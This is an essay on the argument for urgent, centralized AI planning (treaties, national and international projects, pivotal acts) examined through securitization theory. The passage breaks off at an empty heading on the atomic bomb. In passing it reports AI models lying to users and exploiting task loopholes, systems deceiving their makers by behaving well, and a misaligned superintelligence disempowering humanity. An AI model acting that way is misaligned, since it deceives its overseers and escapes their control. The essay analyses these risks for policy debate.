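# Emergency politics and the case for urgent, centralized AI planning

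## What is the urgency argument for planning AI's future centrally?

Proponents of the urgency argument want a small authority to decide how humanity handles the arrival of advanced AI. They believe the danger is acute and leaves too little time for decentralized trial and error, so a central plan makes sense even if its planners know less than they would like. They propose a designed endgame, which is a plan for how the transition to advanced AI should end that one authority or a few would draw up in advance and carry out. Some plans would have a government build the technology first, and others would forbid everyone to build it. Many critics doubt that any planner could know enough. Others object to the appeal to emergency itself, which they see as a political act with a bad history.

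The older of the two doubts is about whether planners can know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Much of it is about temporary circumstances, such as a ship sailing half empty or a machine standing idle, and people on the spot can act on it long before a planning board could collect it. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, reached a related conclusion in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) from schemes such as Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages. Officials created a simplified picture of society that they could see from the center, then governed as if it were accurate. They lost what Scott called mētis, the practical know-how people gain by doing a job in a particular place. Applied to AI, the argument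 is that no committee knows which safety methods will work or how companies will react to a rule, and that people usually find out such things through many independent attempts.

Defenders of a central plan for AI grant that governments should usually leave industry and research alone, but they argue that AI is an exception. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the manifesto *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls himself "a big believer in the American private sector" and says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but still propose some. These writers argue that trial and error works because people survive the errors, and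 that people may not survive errors with AI.

### The danger

An existential risk is the risk of an event from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or brings about "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". A permanent worldwide dictatorship might count under that definition, even if nobody died.

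The AI that worries people most is superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at about the human level across such tasks, and they expect it to come first. If AGI can do AI research, it may help build its own successors. This feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, might produce superintelligence within months or a few years of AGI.

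Such a system would be dangerous because its behavior comes from training rather than from rules that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the weights how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. The alignment problem is how to get the system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might disempower humanity either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues also worry about engineered pandemics, war, mass unemployment and police-state surveillance, but they think humanity could probably survive those.

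A response to such a danger might have to bypass ordinary politics, in which people make binding decisions under rules that let others contest and undo them. A legislature votes, a court reviews the result, and an election can replace the people who decided. Between states, ordinary politics means negotiation, ratification and usually some right to leave the agreement.

### The premises and the evidence they need

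Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI threatens human extinction or a loss just as permanent.
2. The danger is near.
3. Nobody can correct a serious error afterwards.
4. Companies and states acting separately will not avert the danger.
5. A central authority can avert it.
6. Therefore central action should override slower deliberation.

A harm, however large, is existential only if the loss is permanent, so evidence of existential danger has to show how that could happen. Scher and colleagues cite expert opinion and the behavior of existing models. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Existing models also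 lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The opinions show that people who know the technology take the danger seriously, though none of them has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The misbehavior is direct evidence about today's training methods, but it takes a good deal of theory to conclude from a model cheating on a coding task that a later one could end human control, and experts disagree widely about that theory.

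The urgency argument requires a central authority that can act before the danger arrives and a deliberative process that cannot. A danger fifty years away probably fails this test, as does one six months away if the authority would take two years to set up. Bostrom writes that it can take decades to explain why states need an agreement, negotiate it and build the institutions, yet protection may be needed soon after everyone can see the danger, or even before. On how much time is left, Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, expected superintelligence by 2030.

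The urgency argument's direct reply to Hayek and Scott is that nobody can correct a serious error. The best-known advocate of this claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. He thinks they have neither, because a system able to kill everyone must behave well on the first critical try, and experiments on weaker systems will miss problems that appear only at dangerous levels of ability. For example, only a sufficiently clever system can deceive its makers by behaving well. Supporting the claim would require showing that failures do stay hidden like this, and that people would have no time to switch off a dangerous system. The claim also weakens the case for central planning, because a central authority would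 have only one try too, possibly with fewer people checking its work.

The argument that separate actors will not avert the danger rests on their incentives. Each company or country gains by pressing ahead while everyone shares the risk, so if one holds back, it mainly gives another the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Bostrom cites the Cold War as a precedent, since both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible but managed only limited disarmament over several decades. But he also credits treaties and anti-proliferation work with helping to keep the number of nuclear states to nine, and states did that without a world authority.

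The evidence is thinnest on whether a central authority could do the job. It would have to find violators, guard secrets and settle technical questions that divide experts, for as long as the danger lasted. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single world laboratory for advanced AI but leaves aside whether the scheme is politically feasible.

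Someone who accepts all five premises must still compare the risk a central plan would remove with the risk it would add. Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe if politics goes on as usual, r the fraction of that chance the plan would remove, and q the chance it would add of some other permanent disaster, such as a lasting tyranny. The plan improves humanity's odds only if q is smaller than r × p. If p is 10% and r is one half, the plan must add less than a 5% chance of such a disaster. Scher and colleagues in effect argue that q is negative. They write that on the present course, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence, so a halt would reduce the risk of tyranny even though it involves tracking chips and researchers. This argument is more useful to supporters of a ban than to those who want a single project to build superintelligence.

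### Five proposals

Bostrom supplies the general theory, and AI is only one of the technologies he has in mind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilization would be very unlikely to survive this in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

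Bostrom's remedy is to close the two gaps in government with preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would watch people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. In the most extreme version, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Bostrom calculates that this could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person. Global governance would make states comply, either through a strong institution or through one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest.

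Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, because he takes them to be well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He writes that if the wrong ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", and he concedes that even a surveillance system on standby would make oppression more likely. But he suggests that a careful system begun in calm times might preempt a worse one begun in a crisis. This argument for urgency is more cautious than most, because the aim of acting early is to avoid designing such powers in a panic.

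Yudkowsky proposes a "pivotal act" rather than a standing institution. A pivotal act is an action that decisively changes the situation for the better, which for AI means stopping everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. His usual example is an AGI that burns all GPUs, the specialized chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would require. He argues that milder steps would fail because two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He expected every known candidate for a pivotal act to remain politically unacceptable, so whoever performed one could hardly ask permission first. He also doubted that anyone was on course to align a system capable of performing one.

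Aschenbrenner's Project is a crash program under the US government. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He says he is mainly forecasting that Washington will step in by 2027 or 2028 whatever anyone recommends, but he also calls the Project the only sane option. He argues that a private company cannot keep China from stealing its models' weights, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what will be a military weapon. He also argues that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. His plan keeps some checks, including a role for Congress and Senate confirmation of key officials. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Aschenbrenner's manifesto brought the idea into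 the mainstream, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Critics object that Aschenbrenner presents the threat largely as one to the United States and its allies, and that this framing may feed the race he describes.

An international project would spread this authority over several governments. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted one highly secure facility to be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium elsewhere on training above a set amount of computing power. Its scientists would sign nondisclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives a more detailed design modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications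 satellites from the 1960s. The project would have nine founding members, all democracies, and the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Decisions about the goals to build into the AI, or about releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block these decisions but not make them alone. Every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and all members would ban frontier training outside the project.

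Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the reason for so many precautions. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice, without anyone having chosen it for that role. Forethought's researchers disagree about centralizing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* offers a guess, stated as very uncertain, that centralization would probably be harmful on balance because it concentrates power. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes another alternative, which would leave development to government-regulated ventures open to investors from many countries.

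Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would stop the technology instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and monitors those using more than 10²². Some models that existed in 2025 had already passed the 10²⁴ limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Any cluster of chips worth more than about half a million dollars would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a violator's work.

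A limit on computing power would not contain AI capabilities for long by itself, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. To keep capabilities still, the coalition would have to lower its limit at the same rate. After five years the limit would be 243 times lower, at around 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the treaty begins monitoring. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues would therefore extend the controls from machines to what people may study, by restricting research on algorithms and having states interview the researchers able to do it, perhaps tens of thousands of people. They say they dislike this part of the plan.

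Prohibition has also entered national politics. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that legislators in both the United States and Britain have bills to ban superintelligence. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) argued against waiting for another warning shot. Miotti also co-wrote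 the 2023 plan for a single world laboratory with two others, so much the same sense of urgency has led one person to both kinds of plan. The language at the United Nations was milder. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but insisted that the urgency required practical solutions.

Anyone who builds superintelligence has to solve alignment on the first try. A ban involves the easier task of recognizing the forbidden activity, although Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The knowledge objection is therefore stronger against a government project than against a ban. In practice, plans to build and plans to ban overlap. Aschenbrenner would have the United States enforce nonproliferation on other countries, and the international projects would outlaw frontier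 training by anyone else. A pivotal act means building one system to prevent the rest. The treaty lists a globally monitored project to develop AI among its possible conditions for lifting the limits.

| Proposal | Who would hold power | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing and global governance (Bostrom) | States over their citizens; a global institution or a dominant superpower over states | No term; the danger could be permanent |
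| Pivotal act (Yudkowsky) | Whoever first controls a capable enough AGI | A single act with lasting effects |
| The Project (*Situational Awareness*) | The US government, with contractors and some congressional oversight | Until the "initial peril has passed"; military uses stay with the government |
| Treaty against superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades |
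| International project (Forethought) | A board of governments with a US voting majority | Interim terms; a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

Only the Forethought design sets a date, and the project would continue after it under a new arrangement. Aschenbrenner gives no test for when the peril is over. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, but leave the details open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses.

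### The emergency objection

The emergency objection to these plans consists of three claims. The first is that calling AI an existential emergency is itself a political act, which international relations scholars study as securitization, and that people who accept the label tend also to accept the removal of checks that might have caught a bad plan. The second is that governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, or used them for other purposes. The third is that planners would lack legitimacy even if they were right about the danger, because they would be deciding the future of billions of people who never authorized them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one could be false without undermining the others. Someone can hold all three and still believe that AI may well kill everyone.

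## What happens when an issue is declared an existential threat?

The idea that declaring an existential threat is a political act comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen in the 1990s. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, set out the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which became the school's standard text.

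In the 1980s, many scholars wanted the word "security" to cover the environment, welfare and migration too, because they thought governments worried too much about armies. Wæver objected that they assumed more security is always better. Because of its history in war and diplomacy, the word suggests a threat, a defense and a state in charge of the defense. He wanted to study how people change an issue by describing it in those terms.

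### From ordinary issue to emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale. At one end are non-politicized issues, which the state does not deal with and nobody debates in public. In the middle are politicized issues, which are part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on them, and people argue about both. At the far end are securitized issues, which people accept as existential threats that justify measures outside the usual rules. An issue can move along the scale in either direction.

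The priority given to a threat need not match the number of people it kills. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) contrasts terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people each year. Most societies accept road accidents as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The comparison is a little unfair, because past deaths are a poor guide to a danger whose worst case has not happened yet. People who fear AI would say the same about AI.

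An issue becomes securitized through a speech act, an utterance that performs an action. Someone who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. Wæver argues that "security" works the same way. A head of government who says that some development threatens the nation's survival is claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The speaker need not use the word "security", as long as the claim has this form.

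An issue declared an existential threat takes priority over other issues. For Wæver, a security problem is one that could "alter the premises for all other questions". A state that loses its independence can no longer decide anything about schools or taxes, so defending that independence comes first. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe applies the same reasoning to humanity's whole future.

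In the 1998 book, the securitizing actor is whoever declares the existential threat, usually a political leader, an official or a lobby. The referent object is what the actor says is under threat and has a right to survive, such as a nation. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs before extraordinary measures become legitimate. Depending on the measure, that might be a cabinet, a legislature or the voters.

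The book also lists facilitating conditions, which make people more likely to accept the claim. It helps if the claim follows the usual plot of an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out, if the speaker has enough authority for people to listen, and if the threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks on a border. AI meets the first two conditions better than the third. The urgency argument follows the plot closely, and some of the people who make it are eminent scientists, but data centers don't look threatening in the way tanks do.

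An actor who declares an existential threat has made only a securitizing move until the audience accepts the claim. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, who reserve the word "securitization" for a speech act that creates a shared understanding. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, the audience has to both agree on the nature of the threat and support extraordinary measures. Someone may agree that AI could kill everyone and still oppose giving a single laboratory a monopoly on it.

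*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes how the United States has framed Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether this framing succeeds depends on European companies, publics and policymakers, many of whom have commercial ties to Chinese suppliers and good experiences with the technology.

Declaring an existential threat is also risky for the speaker. Wæver compares it to raising a bet, because it turns one dispute into a test of the whole political order. A government that fails the test loses more than the original dispute. He thinks this is why small states often avoid calling something a threat to their sovereignty when they could do nothing about it. His example is Finland's dealings with the Soviet Union.

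### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Wæver developed the theory by thinking about communist Eastern Europe. The governments there feared their own societies and saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible threat to the system, which gave them a pretext for acting against anyone who went too far. Reformers therefore had to bring about change without provoking a security response. West German Social Democrats and other supporters of détente, the easing of relations between East and West, tried to do this by reassuring the regimes. They reasoned that if a regime felt safe, it would have fewer excuses for repression, and more of its dealings with the West could be treated as ordinary trade, culture or politics.

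Wæver calls the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining "desecuritization." His slogan was "less security, more politics!" In 1989, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe collapsed when nobody in the ruling elites would step forward to call for order, which Wæver interprets as a failed security speech act. He concedes that détente did not bring the regimes down, though he thinks it had softened them beforehand.

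In Wæver's account, people who face a threat are secure if they have an answer to it and insecure if they don't. Either way, they organize their politics around the threat, so governments cannot end this kind of politics by providing more security. It ends only when people stop discussing the issue as a threat. Lene Hansen points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement is still about threats. An issue is desecuritized when people start to treat it as something else.

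Wæver also asked whether environmentalists should call pollution a security problem. Many had begun to, because the label signals danger and mobilizes people. He thought it was a mistake, and most of the reasons he gives would apply to AI:

- The label hands the problem to the state, and the centralized agencies that repel invasions may be bad at solving it.
- It encourages people to look for a foreign enemy and to overlook what they contribute to the problem themselves. An American government preoccupied with Chinese laboratories might pay too little attention to its own.
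- It draws attention away from remedies that work through many separate decisions. Buzan thought it might do more good to make producers and consumers account for environmental costs than to arm the state with emergency powers. The equivalents for AI would be liability law and insurance.

One argument against environmental security is weaker for AI. Buzan observed that environmental harm is mostly unintentional, whereas security has traditionally been about one side trying to impose its will on another. A misaligned superintelligence might pursue goals and act to defeat anyone who opposed it, so it would resemble an enemy more than pollution does.

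Wæver did not recommend desecuritization in every case. In a passage that Hansen quotes, he expected some scenarios to be so worrying that responsible people ought to securitize them "in order to block the worst". He thought a return to power rivalries and war in Europe might be one such scenario. A supporter of the urgency argument could therefore accept his whole theory and argue that AI is another.

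Hansen distinguishes four ways an issue can stop being treated as an emergency, and some are better than others. People may resolve the danger and return the issue to public debate. They may let it recede while the underlying conflict continues, as happened under détente. A new threat may replace the old one. Or the issue may drop out of politics while people who are still in danger go unheard, which Hansen calls silencing. If AI companies persuaded governments that extinction was a technical matter for the companies' own engineers, the issue would be silenced in this sense, and the public would have no more say than under an emergency decree.

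### The 2023 statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Many people remember it as the moment when the AI industry declared an emergency, so it is a good test case for the theory.

The possible securitizing actors are the people who signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signers on the day of publication. The best-known signers had scientific or commercial prestige but no power to command a government. Altman and Hassabis differ from the speakers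 in Wæver's examples, who want the power to stop somebody else. The two men ran companies that were building the technology they warned about. They could have slowed some of that work without anyone's permission, although by the logic of the urgency argument, a company that held back alone would mainly have helped its rivals.

The referent object is humanity. The sentence doesn't mention it, but nothing else could go extinct in the relevant sense.

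The audience is harder to identify. A "global priority" sounds like a matter for governments, but the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*. The preamble, which appears in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter to prioritize 'mitigating the risk of extinction from AI'*, suggests that the signers were also addressing their colleagues. Its stated aims are to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who had worried in private could now see that Hinton worried too, and that other people had seen it.

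The signers asked for mitigation to be a priority and proposed no extraordinary measure, such as a ban, a new authority or an exemption from any law. Mitigation could mean anything from research grants to a treaty, and governments set priorities every year when they write budgets. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could suggest either routine or extraordinary measures. Governments deal with both threats partly through routine work such as vaccine research and arms control talks, but both have also led to drastic powers, including lockdowns and a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

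By the school's own definitions, then, the statement presents an existential threat, which a securitizing move requires, but makes no claim to exceptional means. It is better described as an attempt to politicize an issue that most governments had ignored. Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, complained that scholars use "securitization" both for raising an issue above politics and for nearly the opposite, rescuing it from neglect by putting it on the agenda. When Finland's government declared some military questions off-limits in its policy toward northern Europe, some observers called this securitization and others called it desecuritization. The 2023 statement is easy to misread for the same reason, since its signers used the most alarming word available to start a debate.

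A skeptic could answer that anyone who later proposes an exceptional measure can cite such a statement, using the signatures to lend authority to a plan the signers never saw. Readers also tend to remember a stronger claim than the one in the text. The Center for AI Safety's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signers only asked that AI be a priority alongside nuclear war. The statement is not a demand for emergency powers, but these are good reasons to watch how people use it.

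The same test gives unexpected results for some of the plans for AI. Senator Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence is about as drastic as AI policy gets, but its passage would be ordinary politics because Congress would debate it, courts could review it and a later Congress could repeal it. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is at the other extreme. In the school's terms it would not even be a successful securitization, because whoever performed it would be using force without an audience's consent, having failed to persuade anyone or never tried.

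### Routine administration and risk

Issues can also become security matters without a dramatic declaration. The Paris School, whose members include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies how this happens through routine administration. Its members have written a good deal about migration in Europe, where border guards, police forces and the people who run databases can turn migrants into a security problem through visa checks and shared watch lists. Private citizens can do something similar. Hansen mentions Roxanne Lynn Doty's research on vigilantes at the US-Mexico border, who were carrying out security practices long before officials used the language of security.

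Hansen thinks the Copenhagen School can account for such cases. Sometimes people have accepted a threat so often that officials no longer need to make the case for it again. In other cases nobody ever approved the practice, and critics can then publicize it and make politicians defend it or stop it. This is a fair answer where critics can find out what officials are doing, but it is less reassuring about agencies that work in secret.

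The Paris School's work implies that AI controls could build up without a debate about them as a whole. A government might introduce export licenses for chips, then security clearances for researchers, and each measure might look sensible by itself. This also applies to plans that begin with public consent. After a long and open debate, legislatures could ratify the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Officials would then have to keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved, and decide which researchers to interview. Those later decisions might matter more to the people affected than the original vote.

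Olaf Corry proposed a different amendment in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), an article about climate policy. Other scholars had argued that risk was effectively the new security, and that governments were using it to make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to merely hypothetical dangers. Corry thought talk of risk had its own logic, which he called riskification. Securitizing an issue means pointing to a threat that would cause harm directly and calling for a defense against it, while riskifying it means proposing to govern "the conditions of possibility for harm". An arsonist is a threat to a city, while wooden buildings are a condition that makes a great fire possible. The police can arrest the arsonist, but making the city less flammable takes building codes and many years.

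Several ideas about AI fit this description better than they fit securitization. The 2023 statement is about mitigating a risk. Scher and colleagues would limit computing power because computing power makes superintelligence possible, though it does no harm by itself. Aschenbrenner's plan is closer to a classic securitizing move because it involves beating a rival.

Riskification often leads to measures milder than emergency powers, such as building codes, but it can also support extreme ones. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is a condition of possibility for harm in Corry's sense, and one way Bostrom considers governing it is to have everyone on Earth wear cameras and microphones. Policies of this kind are also hard to end, because the conditions that make a disaster possible may last as long as the technology does, whereas a war ends when the enemy surrenders.

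### If the threat is real

Knudsen criticized the theory's ambiguous vocabulary, but his more serious complaint was that Wæver studies the use of the word "security" and deliberately sets aside whether a state faces any danger. Knudsen accepts that politicians sometimes imagine threats, but he doubts that large numbers of them do so at the same time, or most of the time. He especially objects to the treatment of urgency. He writes that Wæver had good reason to worry about politicians who use it to create panic, but that some situations really are urgent, and scholars need to study them to find democratic procedures that can cope. He also thought the theory suited the Cold War better than the years after it, when outsiders had found it easier to influence security policy. His article came out in September 2001, and events over the next few years weakened that part of his argument.

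His main point is correct, and it limits how critics of the urgency argument can use the theory. Even a complete history of how extinction from AI became a respectable worry would not show whether AI will kill anyone. Astronomers who discovered an asteroid heading for Earth would also have to persuade an audience to accept exceptional measures. Securitization theory therefore cannot refute the premises that advanced AI threatens extinction, that the danger is near and that nobody could correct a serious error. Some critics point out that AI companies benefit from talk about how powerful their products are. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but doing so requires evidence about AI.

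Wæver replies that he was never trying to measure danger. In a later formulation, which appears in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, he describes "securityness" as a quality "not of threats but of their handling". Two governments may handle the same danger differently, and he wants to know what effect that has. Even when the threat is real, how a government handles it can affect dissent, disclosure and the range of alternatives.

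Dissent becomes harder because a critic of the plan can look like an ally of the threat. Regimes in Eastern Europe treated demands for reform as attacks on the system's survival. A national AI project would probably be gentler with its critics, but a researcher who wanted to stop and recheck an alignment method would still be asking for a delay while a rival caught up. Colleagues who believed national survival depended on winning would have a strong reason not to listen.

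A securitizing actor can also claim a right to keep information from the public. Hansen calls an audience's acceptance "a leap of faith" because people who agree to emergency measures may never receive the facts that would have changed their minds. The secure site in Aschenbrenner's plan and the nondisclosure agreements in Hausenloy and colleagues' plan would both restrict what the public could learn. There are good arguments for some of this secrecy, because a thief who copied a model's weights might be much less careful with them. But secrecy would also keep out the independent researchers most likely to notice that a system was deceiving its makers.

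Alternatives also tend to disappear from the debate. Wæver cites research on how talk of security threats in Europe was displacing an older view of immigration as a humanitarian or economic question. He also noticed that supporters of European integration had begun to present only two options. After German unification, French President François Mitterrand argued that Europe had to integrate to avoid "the Europe of War", which largely excluded the possibility of peace with less integration. When Aschenbrenner calls a government project the only sane option, he leaves out regulated private development, a joint international project and a halt, all of which have serious advocates.

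This reply affects the earlier comparison of q with r × p, where p is the chance of catastrophe under ordinary politics. Securitization theory gives reasons to lower r, the fraction of p that a central plan would remove, because a plan with fewer critics is more likely to contain an unnoticed mistake. It also gives reasons to raise q, the chance of a new permanent disaster, because the people in charge would face fewer obstacles to abusing their power. The theory provides no estimate of p, and someone can accept both adjustments without doubting that AI is dangerous.

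But the reply is partly true by definition. The Copenhagen School counts an issue as securitized only if people accept measures outside normal politics, so a securitized issue will have fewer of the normal checks. That doesn't mean that calling AI an existential threat will always remove those checks, or that losing them would do more harm than the delays they cause. Paul Roe's *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (2012) challenges the assumption that talk of security always has the same logic. The 2023 statement is a small piece of evidence for Roe's view, since its signers named the most extreme danger possible and then asked for a discussion. Finding out how often governments abuse emergency powers requires historical evidence.

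## Does it matter whether the nation or humanity is said to be at risk?

Wæver's early examples of securitization were mostly about states and nations, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction was about humanity. Some critics of Aschenbrenner think this difference matters a great deal. They expect a government that sees AI as a threat to the nation to race its rivals, and hope governments that see it as a threat to everyone will hold back together. People also described the atomic bomb and the loss of the ozone layer as threats to humanity, so there is some history to check this view against.

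### Threats larger than a state

The Copenhagen School concentrated on states for practical reasons. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver explain that organized groups easily come to see each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals to something larger has trouble finding an audience. But they thought the school had neglected what happens above the level of states. They use "macrosecuritization" for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

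A macrosecuritization can group many smaller conflicts under one heading. Juha Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, gives the example of Indonesia during the Cold War, where officials could tie a local conflict to the worldwide one by presenting socialists as another of the "bad elements" working against social order. The American war on terror fit Indonesian politics less well, although the United States was by then the strongest power.

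Buzan and Wæver list four macrosecuritizations: the Cold War, the war on terror, the campaign against nuclear weapons and climate change. Each side in the Cold War offered a way of life it thought best for everyone, while campaigners against nuclear weapons point to a physical danger. The possibility of extinction from AI is also a physical danger, but Aschenbrenner's appeals to "the free world" have more in common with the Cold War.

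Appeals to national security also have legal backing that appeals to global security lack. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers once somebody declares a national emergency, but Vuori points out that an international declaration of a climate emergency doesn't automatically empower anyone. Someone who speaks for humanity has to persuade states one at a time, and each can refuse.

### Why great powers fail to agree

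Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. He defended his doctoral dissertation in October 2022 and died five months later (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He called this problem macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue describes it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

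Sears's explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody can both declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology itself threatens everyone, and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival might get the technology first, and the nation should arm itself. If the national account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger.

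Sears thought three conditions affect which account wins: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the power and the motive to sway the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. He looked at ten attempts to treat something as a threat to humanity. The efforts against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer at least partly succeeded. The other six failed: international control of atomic energy, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. The three cases he studied in detail were atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

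Ten cases are not many, and they overlap, with four about nuclear weapons and two about the climate. The sorting is also open to dispute. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, an admiring memorial, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history. By Sears's own definition it looks more like a failure, since the great powers agreed and the danger grew anyway. Belfield also suggests a case that Sears left out, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defenses in 1972 because each wanted to be sure it could still retaliate after an attack. Rivals can apparently restrain themselves while still thinking about national survival.

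### The atomic bomb

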